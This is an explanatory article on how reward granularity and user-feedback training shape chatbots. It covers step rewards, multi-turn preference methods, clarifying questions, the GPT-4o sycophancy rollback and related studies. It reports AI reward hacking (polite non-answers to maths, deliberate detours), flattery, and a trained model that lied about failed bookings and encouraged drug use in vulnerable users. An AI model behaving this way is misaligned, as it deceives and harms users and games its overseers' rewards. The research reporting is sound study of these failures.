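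Taking the minimum only delayed the hacking. After about 270 updates, the model began to answer maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model's score for a step doesn't depend on whether any steps follow it. A polite remark also contains no mistake, so no low-scoring step brings down the minimum.

Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. Nine-tenths of the improvement came from a single benchmark, but the combination also produced the best average for the two other models trained in the study. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) likewise recommends making credit for intermediate actions depend on final success.

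The way developers measure progress also matters. An earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), gives each part of a solution a bonus equal to the final result minus the chance of success when that part began. If a model goes from a 0.2 chance to 0.6 and then succeeds, its bonuses total 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. If it reaches 0.6, falls to 0.1, and returns to 0.6 before succeeding, they total 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.5, so the detour more than doubles its bonus. If each part were instead rewarded for the change in the chance of success, the fall and the recovery would cancel.

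In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that the chance of success dropped more often late in training with MRT than with their method, which rewards changes. They interpret this as the model deliberately getting into trouble so that it could recover, though the drops alone don't show why they happened. They also penalize length, deliberately giving up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Compared with outcome rewards alone, their method raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points on three models and shortened solutions by 23% to 32%. Performance collapsed when the length penalty was too high, which they attribute to the model cutting its reasoning short.

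Ai and colleagues also varied how often they estimated progress. Accuracy rose substantially as they increased the number of parts per solution from one to eight, but 16 or 24 parts brought no clear further gain, while training kept requiring more compute.

Step rewards don't always help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many designs on models of three sizes and found none that worked. A good step was hard to define, and a definition that suited algebra did not suit logic. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites a benchmark on which step-level reward models did worse than general-purpose language models on problems unlike those the reward models were trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a reward model favours steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while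 becoming less reliable. Rewarding progress doesn't prevent this if the same unreliable reward model also scores the final result.

### Dividing one score among many words

Developers can also make feedback finer without asking people for more ratings. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide the reward model's score for a reply among its tokens, which are words or word fragments. They base each token's share on its attention weight, which measures how much the token contributes to the reward model's calculation. If a reply scores 8, a token with a weight of 0.6 receives 4.8.

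The paper proves that splitting a reply's score into shares doesn't change the best policy, and its proof treats the split as potential-based shaping. The potential it uses depends on the score of the finished reply, which isn't known while the model is still writing, so the 1999 theorem on shaping fits only loosely. But the conclusion follows more simply from the shares adding up to the original score, because without discounting, every complete reply then receives the same total reward as before.

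When the task was writing positive film reviews, the method matched ordinary RLHF's best result in fewer than half as many training steps. For chatbot replies, its average reward during training was 6.55, compared with 5.78 for a single score at the end. Dividing the score equally among all the tokens gave 6.44, so most of the benefit for chatbot replies came from spreading the reward, rather than from how it was divided. On the film reviews, equal shares did worse than a single score (6.60 against 7.21), but they kept training stable on long reviews, where ordinary RLHF often failed.

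Attention weights are a rough guide to what earned the score. They are never negative, so if the total is positive, a good sentence and a bad one in the same reply both receive credit. *SCAR* instead uses Shapley values from game theory, which average how much each part adds to the score when the parts are added in different orders. Suppose one paragraph would score 2 alone, another would score 4 alone, and the two would score 10 together. The first adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 4. The second adds 4 or 8, so its share is 6.

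Neither method adds human judgement. If a user gave a reply a high score because it flattered her, dividing that score better across the reply would help the model learn to flatter faster. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that easier optimisation could make a reward model's errors easier to exploit, although they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

### Learning from graded scores for whole episodes

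Some qualities don't belong to any single step. A week of dinners can be monotonous even if each dinner is good, and rating each dinner separately would not show this. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that receive one score for each whole episode, on a scale with several levels instead of just success or failure.

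Their algorithm estimates how features of an episode affect its score, then tries policies that might be very good, given the uncertainty in those estimates. They proved that its total shortfall compared with the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. After four times as many episodes, the total shortfall is about twice as large, so the average shortfall per episode is about half as large. In simulated grid worlds, the algorithm learned the best policy.

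The proof assumes that the learner already knows how its actions affect the world and which features of an episode matter. Neither assumption is realistic for a chatbot. The guaranteed margin of error is also so wide that Elahi and colleagues used a narrower one in their simulations. Still, a coarse score can be enough to learn from, and it can cover qualities that step ratings leave out.

### When finer ratings help

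Finer feedback helps most when trajectories are long, raters can recognise a useful step, and a reliable final result determines the total reward. It distorts learning when developers treat every favourable judgement as a benefit in itself. So the woman planning her dinners could estimate after each reply how likely she is to end up with a good week of meals, instead of scoring the reply itself. A clarifying question that annoys her might still raise her estimate from 40% to 50%, and the developer could reward that change.

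Asking for her current estimate and subtracting the previous one is safer than asking how much progress each reply made. If she rated progress directly, she might give more for an improvement than she took away for an equal setback, so a setback followed by a full recovery would earn a net reward. If she were loss averse, she might take away more for the setback, which would discourage a worthwhile detour. With estimates, a fall from 50% to 40% and a recovery to 50% always cancel. Setlur et al. and Ai et al. got their estimates from models, so their results don't show how well people could supply them.

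Her annoyance may also matter in itself. If so, the developer should count it as a harm and total it separately from her estimates of progress. The final score needs the most care, because shaping preserves whatever that score rewards, including its mistakes. If she gives that score before she has cooked any of the dinners, step-by-step feedback will help the chatbot learn faster to write plans that look good on first reading.

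## Do ratings of single replies make whole conversations worse?

In the dinner example, the woman's ratings of single replies favour the better conversation only if she considers how the conversation would continue after each opening. Otherwise, she rates the quick guess above the clarifying question.

Replies that are good on their own can also work badly together. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants to write an engaging article. A chatbot might draft a good introduction and then a good conclusion that doesn't fit it. A rater who judges the conclusion can see the mismatch but can only choose between conclusions, so nobody asks whether a different introduction would have led to a better article.

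### Comparing whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that raters should compare finished conversations rather than single replies. A seller's very high opening price could be part of a plan that ends in a better sale, even if it seems like a mistake at first. Similarly, a rater who compares a clarifying question with a direct answer has to guess how the user will respond and how well the chatbot will use the response.

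In their method, two conversations start from the same situation and run to the end, then a rater picks the better one. The conversations can differ from the first reply, so raters also compare conversations with different openings, which turn-by-turn ratings leave out.

One preference now covers many replies, so the credit assignment problem returns. Shani and colleagues estimate a number, Q, for each possible reply. It is roughly the chance that a conversation containing this reply will beat a whole conversation by the current model. After each round of training, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

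(original probability)^(αη) × (current probability)^(1 − αη) × exp(ηQ)

The original probability is the model's probability before this training began. The constant η sets the size of each change, and α sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original probabilities. Suppose a question and a guess were equally likely originally and still are, and Q is 0.7 for the question and 0.5 for the guess. With η at 1, one round raises the question's probability from 50% to 55%, because the question becomes exp(0.2), or about 1.22, times as likely as the guess.

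The researchers call this method Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). They proved that, with exact values of Q, it approaches a model that no other model would beat more than half the time, after accounting for a penalty for moving away from the starting point. They also built a multi-turn version of RLHF, which uses a reward model's score for the finished conversation instead of the chance of winning.

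To test both, they created a task in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model without knowing how the student likes to learn. Some students, for example, want discussion and become anxious during lectures. The teacher and student were small language models, and Google's Gemini Ultra replaced human raters. For the single-turn version of RLHF, Gemini Ultra compared two replies at each turn and was instructed to consider their effect on the whole conversation.

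The table shows how often models trained on whole conversations beat the model trained with single-turn RLHF. Flan-T5 is a much smaller judge that the researchers used for a wider set of comparisons.

| Training on whole conversations | Gemini Ultra as judge, 770-million-parameter models | Gemini Ultra as judge, 3-billion-parameter models | Flan-T5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% | 60.1% |
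| MTPO (best variant) | 72.3% | 95.1% | 64.6% |

(The article also lists single-turn RLHF as winning 6.9% of its contests with the larger MTPO model, which would put MTPO's figure at 93.1%.)

The first row is the better test of what one rating should cover, because both models were trained with RLHF. Multi-turn RLHF's advantage there ranges from slight to large, and it also depends on the opponent. With Flan-T5 as judge, single-turn RLHF beat the model from before preference training 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for multi-turn RLHF.

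The whole-conversation models had another advantage because they had trained on the same kind of judgement that later decided the contests. A second single-turn version partly controls for this. At each turn, the researchers continued the conversation from both replies to the end, then compared the results. The resulting model did no better than the ordinary single-turn model, winning 48.5% of their contests, and it lost to multi-turn RLHF 59.2% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that these comparisons become outdated as the model changes, and that they cover only replies that share the same earlier conversation.

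In another task, a model playing a car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. Training on preferences between conversations gave it an average score of 58.6, about the same as training on the prices themselves (58.4). Simple preferences can therefore contain enough information for a model to learn from, but the experiment didn't test training on single turns. Neither task involved human raters, so the results don't show whether people's judgements would be more useful if they rated whole conversations instead of single replies.

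### Teaching a model to ask

Single-reply ratings seem most likely to mislead when the reply is a clarifying question, because the rater sees the question before it has helped anyone. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why chatbots often answer an ambiguous request by assuming one meaning.

Suppose five people ask a chatbot who won the football championship. Three mean American football and two mean soccer. An immediate answer about American football satisfies three of them. Asking which sport they mean could satisfy all five, but only if the chatbot knows both answers. If it gets the soccer result wrong, asking still satisfies only three people, and all five have to send an extra message.

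Zhang and colleagues propose that each annotator should answer the clarifying question, read the chatbot's next reply and only then say whether they got what they wanted. The first reply that satisfies the most annotators wins, and a direct answer wins ties. In the example, the clarifying question wins five to three if the chatbot can give either result. Otherwise the two tie, so the direct answer wins. This method also addresses the worry that raters will misjudge what a model can do next, because they see its next reply before rating.

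The researchers simulated the annotators. They used real Google searches that several people had answered, and treated each different answer as what one user wanted. A language model played each user and replied to the clarifying questions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model gives wrong answers or misses answers that users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
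|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, preferences from a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, preferences from the answer after the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of replies, but it helped little in choosing between questions. Judging each question by the answer it led to added at least five points for all three models.

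Looking a turn ahead may not explain the whole gain, because the reward model was a general one for chatbots, whereas the later-turn preferences used the correct answers for this task. The gain also depends on how future turns are scored. When Zhang and colleagues scored questions by how likely the right answers became after the next turn, Llama 2 reached only 27.2, below its score with the single-turn reward model, though the other two models scored higher than they had with it.

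The simulated users also knew the answers to the factual questions they asked, which real users normally don't. The researchers counted an attempt as a failure if the simulated user's reply contained the answer word for word, but subtler hints could have gone undetected. On questions with only one correct answer, where there should be little to clarify, Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 when it asked a clarifying question first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarification can help a model find the right answer even to a clear question, but hints from the simulator would produce the same pattern.

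A chatbot that always asks for clarification would annoy people whose questions were already clear, so the researchers also trained models to decide when to ask. This seems to be harder to learn than what to ask. The Llama 2 version answered directly 44% of the time, and its decisions agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4% for random choices. Its F1 score was 24.3, well below the 32.8 for always asking.

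### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Wu and colleagues apply a similar idea to longer tasks, such as writing a document. To score a reply, they have a simulated user continue the conversation from it several times, then average the scores of the resulting conversations:

score of a conversation = task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success depends on the task, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is right. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1. An AI judge scores interactivity, which includes how well the chatbot engages with the user's needs. If three continuations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the reply receives their average, 0.7. A clarifying question can therefore get a high score without completing any of the task.

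In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code, but the code also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't request. Another reply asks what the user wants. An AI judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but when the conversation was simulated two or three exchanges ahead, the question scored much higher.

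Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, and Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) note in *Found in Conversation* that the amount grows with the length of the conversation. Wu and colleagues therefore used three continuations of at most two exchanges each. Even so, scoring one reply can require six more messages from the simulated user and six more from the chatbot. When they compared simulations of one, two and three exchanges on the document task, longer ones generally gave better results, and two exchanges was a good compromise between results and computation. A version with the same scoring formula but no simulated exchanges did worse, which is good evidence that looking ahead helps.

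Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way and compared it with the original model prompted to ask questions. Accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that worked rose from 11% to 13%. The documents' similarity to the target text rose from 35.0 to 36.8 out of 100. They report these gains as an average improvement of 18.5%, which is relative to the low starting scores. Interactivity improved by 46.3%, but they had trained the model partly to increase it.

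The simulated users were instructed to save effort and make vague or incomplete requests early in the conversation, which again made questions especially valuable. A chatbot that asks for missing details will do well with such users, and less well with people who explain everything at the start. *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Xiang, Pan and Wei, 2026) describes how errors can also build up from one turn to the next if a simulated user misrepresents what real people like. In its example, a simulator wrongly infers that a user likes comedies, and the recommendations drift further from what the user wants.

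### What real users thought

Wu and colleagues also tested their model on 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with help from one of three chatbots. The chatbots were the original Llama model, the same model with the prompt to ask questions, and CollabLLM. Nobody knew which one they had.

Of the people who used CollabLLM, 57% gave their finished document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. CollabLLM's users were also 17.6% more satisfied on average and finished 10.4% faster. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

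Participants also rated the chatbot after every three exchanges. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. A developer who collected ratings only at the start would have underestimated the difference.

The study's rules favoured a chatbot that asks questions. People had to complete at least eight exchanges, so they couldn't stop after two if they already had a good draft. They made notes beforehand but were told not to paste them all into the chat at once. Someone who pasted in all their notes might have found several of the chatbot's questions unnecessary. Even so, one user complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already provided.

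Another test shows how often the model asks when it shouldn't. Given questions about short stories, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% for the original model. However, it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, it makes better decisions than the original only when at least a third of questions are ambiguous:

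0.528p + 0.723(1 − p) = 0.163p + 0.904(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.33

where p is the share of ambiguous questions. For a service where people mostly look up simple facts, the original model could be the better choice. The threshold would be lower in medicine, for example, where a wrong assumption could do more harm than an unnecessary question.

### Do people judge turns and conversations differently?

If the best replies always made up the best conversations, it would hardly matter whether people rated replies or conversations. The InterMT dataset, in which people rated both single turns and whole conversations of text and images, offers some evidence. Chen and colleagues trained judge models on one kind of preference and tested them on the other. Each kind helped to predict the other, but predicting turns from conversations was consistently easier. The researchers think this is because a person's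 overall preferences are more stable, while preferences about a single turn depend on the moment.

The two kinds of rating may agree partly because the same people gave both, and rating the turns could have influenced how they later rated the whole conversation. The ratings also differed in some conversations, where replies scored well individually but drifted from what the user had asked for and left out key steps.

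Chen and colleagues found that judge models captured human preferences better when they learned from single turns than from whole conversations. A likely reason is that learning from whole conversations takes much more data, as does learning from a single score for a long maths solution.

The dataset also raises doubts about using AI judges in place of people. Human annotators agreed with each other about as often on whole conversations (81% to 84%, depending on the quality they were rating) as on single turns (83% to 86%). AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and noticeably less often on whole conversations. Newer models may do better, but Shani and colleagues used an AI judge from 2024 in their experiments on whole conversations.

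He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found little benefit from another kind of multi-turn data. They trained models on preferences between replies to either single prompts or prompts that included earlier conversation. Including the earlier conversation raised scores on the second turn of MT-Bench, a common chatbot test, by 0.7 points, but did not improve results on single-turn tests.

This evidence against whole-conversation ratings is weaker than it may appear, because in both cases each preference still covered one reply, and only the amount of text before that reply changed. He et al. themselves say that current tests give too little weight to long conversations. *SeDT* (2026) similarly argues that tests made up of self-contained turns overestimate how well models handle conversations, because the models never have to combine details from several messages.

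### Why models get lost in conversation

Models have performed much worse in tests that do require them to combine details from several messages. Laban and colleagues took tasks that models could do from a single complete prompt and revealed the details over several messages instead. According to Chen, Wu and Leskovec, performance fell by an average of 39% across fifteen leading models. The models tended to guess missing details and attempt a full answer too early, then stick to their guesses when the user supplied the real details.

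That work first appeared in 2025, and the problem remained in September 2026. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering, and found that most were less accurate and less reliable when a question was split across several turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, so the drop is not inevitable.

Training on single replies is a plausible reason why models get lost in multi-turn conversations. Chen, Wu and Leskovec, citing Wu and colleagues, write that training for immediate rewards reinforces early guessing. But there could be other causes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that performance partly recovers when researchers delete the model's earlier replies, because those replies often confuse it. This is also consistent with early guessing, since a wrong guess stays in the conversation.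 *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the problem to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret their messages. Having a second model rewrite the messages more clearly recovered much of the lost performance, without changing the ratings used in training.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec found a way to fix the problem without rating whole conversations. They first trained models on example conversations in which the chatbot waits or asks for a missing detail. This made the models wait too often, so a second stage taught them when and how to answer. They gave one copy of the model all the details at once, which it handled well, and trained another copy to produce the same final answer after receiving the details one by one. Five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn accuracy on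 school maths problems.

This method gives feedback on every word of the final answer, so it avoids dividing one score among many turns. But it works only when a single message could contain everything the model needs. A maths problem can be written out in full, but someone planning a week of dinners may not know what she wants until she sees a few suggestions. For tasks like hers, developers still need a way to judge how the whole conversation turned out.

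## What happens when a chatbot is trained on users' instant reactions?

Chatbot developers get free feedback from the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that users give as they chat. Users know better than a hired rater what they were asking, but they can rate a reply as soon as they have read it, before they have acted on its advice. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw the new version because it flattered users.

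### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the model's primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If predicted thumbs-ups count 0.7 times as much as the primary reward, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 1.08 to 1.06. Now suppose that memory lets the chatbot mention the user's past successes, which raises the flattering reply's thumbs-up score to 0.9. The flattering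 reply then scores higher, by 1.13 to 1.08. Without the thumbs-up reward, the frank reply would score higher with or without memory.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters was likely to pass. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

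OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. However, The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic, and that managers approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the Khaleej Times reprint of the investigation, cites four employees who said that users of this version were more likely to return daily.

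OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early.

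OpenAI gave two different explanations for the failure. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which could be just as true of feedback collected a month after a reply. Neither account reports the effect of removing only the thumbs-up reward, so we can't tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

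### Training a chatbot to collect hearts

Meta ran a more controlled test of the same idea. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

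| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give a heart to about one in a thousand replies, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual company. It also learned to say goodbye for no reason. In one conversation, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who kept typing gibberish.

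Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to get one. Many of those hearts were probably thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited them to the last reply. Both versions trained with the heart reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without it.

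Meta trained its chatbot on a separate score for each reply, not on the sum of its ratings, so the chatbot gained nothing from prolonging a conversation. The training didn't penalize it for saying goodbye too early, even if a longer conversation would have earned more hearts.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when some users reward harmful replies. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over several rounds using KTO, a method that needs only good-or-bad labels. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. Conversations lasted one or two turns and covered four situations: talking to a therapist, booking travel, asking whether to try something risky, and discussing politics.

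The original model behaved well in nearly all these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the booking software failed, and users couldn't see this. They gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted to hear that these were fine.

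The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

Neither of the main safeguards worked reliably. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. It also improved the model's results on public safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was. The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying, but the model began to talk users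 out of booking instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. It does show that the number doesn't have to be large to cause a problem, and that average ratings or test scores can hide what happens to a small group.

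### What agreement does to the person who receives it

People may like sycophantic replies and still be worse off for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) began by measuring how common such replies are. The researchers gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

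The researchers then ran three experiments with American adults. In the first two, people imagined being in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, after approving replies than after disapproving ones.

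| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects did not clearly change when the reply had a warmer tone or was labelled as written by an AI. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

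People also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions (about 13% more likely in the first and third experiments). The "dependence" in the article's title refers to this stated intention after one session. Cheng and colleagues did not track whether people came back.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences could come from approval making people stubborn, disapproval making them apologetic, or both. In the third experiment, nobody established who had been in the right, so some people may have apologised when they didn't need to. The evidence that approval did harm is stronger for the imagined disputes, because a crowd of outsiders had already judged the person to be at fault.

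In a letter to *Science*, quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questions the use of online comments as a human baseline. Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The objection mainly affects the claim that models agree too often, since the finding that approving replies made people surer of themselves doesn't depend on the baseline.

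### Would people like the flattery less next week?

Cheng and colleagues collected ratings straight after the interaction, as a thumbs-up button does. Whether people would have rated more wisely later depends on why they rated the agreeable reply highly.

| Why someone rates an agreeable reply highly | Rating straight away | Rating a week later, with no news | Rating a week later, after a bad result |
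|---|---|---|---|
| They like agreement, whatever comes of it | High | High | High |
| It felt good at the time | High | Lower | Lower |
| They couldn't foresee the result | High | High | Lower |

Some evidence suggests that users' instant approval lasts. If reports about GPT-4o are right, the flattering version did better on daily return visits as well as on instant ratings. Han and colleagues found that new users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week when the share of replies they gave hearts to on the first day was 10 percentage points higher. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher. People who enjoy chatbots probably give more hearts and also stay longer, so hearts may not indicate much about the quality of the replies. Coming back also doesn't mean that the advice was good. A developer who replaced thumbs-ups with return visits would be using later feedback, but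 might still train a chatbot to flatter users.

People may also not realise the chatbot is flattering them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who believes this has no reason to lower her rating a week later unless she learns something new, such as that her friend is still angry.

The best evidence comes from users' ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to find conversations that might leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, these risky ones received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

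The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then came back to say that it had gone badly, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". These conversations got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. But when users had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory, most showed no regret, and their conversations still got more thumbs-ups than average.

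This pattern fits the last row of the table. People rated the chatbot poorly once they had seen a bad result, and kept rating it well if they never noticed one. But these ratings come from different people and different conversations, and people who return to complain may be unusual. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the high ratings come from short-term thinking or from a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot.

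In Williams and colleagues' booking task, whether a later rating is more informative than an instant one can depend on how the chatbot fails. If it lied about booking a ticket, a traveller who rated it at the airport would have discovered the lie. If it talked her out of the trip, she might never find out that the booking had failed, and her later rating could be as generous as an instant one.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using advice whose result arrives on a known date. Suppose students ask a chatbot for comments on an essay, and some get praise while others get frank criticism. All of them rate the comments immediately. Two weeks later, half rate them again the day before grades come out, and half the day after. If ratings of the praise have already fallen before the grades, the pleasure has faded. If they fall only among students who have seen a poor grade, those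 students could not foresee the result. If students with poor grades still rate the praise highly, they like agreement for its own sake, and waiting won't help. Researchers could also ask another group on the first day to predict their later rating, which would show whether a longer rater horizon can replace the wait.

People may also need to see many replies to recognise flattery. One compliment on a business plan could be sincere, but a user who gets the same compliment on every plan, or sees that strangers get it too, learns that it means little. This could explain why GPT-4o's new version did well in a small test but drew a backlash within days of its full release, though OpenAI's accounts include no test of this idea. The idea also fits the writing study by Wu and colleagues, in which ratings of the more agreeable chatbot fell as the session went on.

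### When an instant reaction is enough

For many requests, users would give the same rating a week later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that chatbots should do more for people's long-term well-being, but they accept that instant preferences work well for judging whether a reply followed instructions, explained something clearly or produced working code. A programmer who runs the code learns within seconds whether it does what she asked. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

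In all these cases, the user can check the result before rating it, which matters more than the subject. Booking a flight is a practical task with a clear right answer, but instant ratings rewarded lying about it because the user couldn't see the error. Code can also run correctly but contain a security hole that nobody finds for a year, so a thumbs-up is good evidence that the code runs but not that it is safe.

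Hearts seem to be a fairly weak guide to factual accuracy. Users give them to factual answers they believe are correct, but Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

Anderson and colleagues are most concerned about relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the pleasant answer and the useful one often differ. They propose an optional mode for chatbots. In this mode, developers would judge the chatbot by later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards a goal, and users would choose whether it should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. People who only want their code fixed could leave the mode off, and developers wouldn't have to give up instant feedback everywhere.

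### Flattery in the models of 2026

OpenAI promised in 2025 to give weight to long-term satisfaction but did not say how it would measure it. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues, who did this research mostly at Anthropic, wrote that most preference datasets still capture short-term preferences, and that training on them may fail to serve users' long-term interests. They added that human feedback remains central to training, although developers now combine it with other material, such as examples generated from written principles.

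That mixture may explain why a reward model can favour risky replies less than users do. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement. Choosing from more replies made little difference to how often the chosen reply did this. The reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies, whereas the raw thumbs-ups would suggest that it encouraged them.

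*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 26 models from six companies behave in personal conversations. The 969 opening messages came from real chats or closely imitated them. An AI judge checked the replies for nine faults, including flattery, going along with doubtful claims, pretending to have human experiences, and trying to keep the user talking. The table gives the share of checks that models failed.

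| Model | Checks failed |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | About 60% |
| Claude Opus, February 2026 | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), April 2026 | 27.2% |
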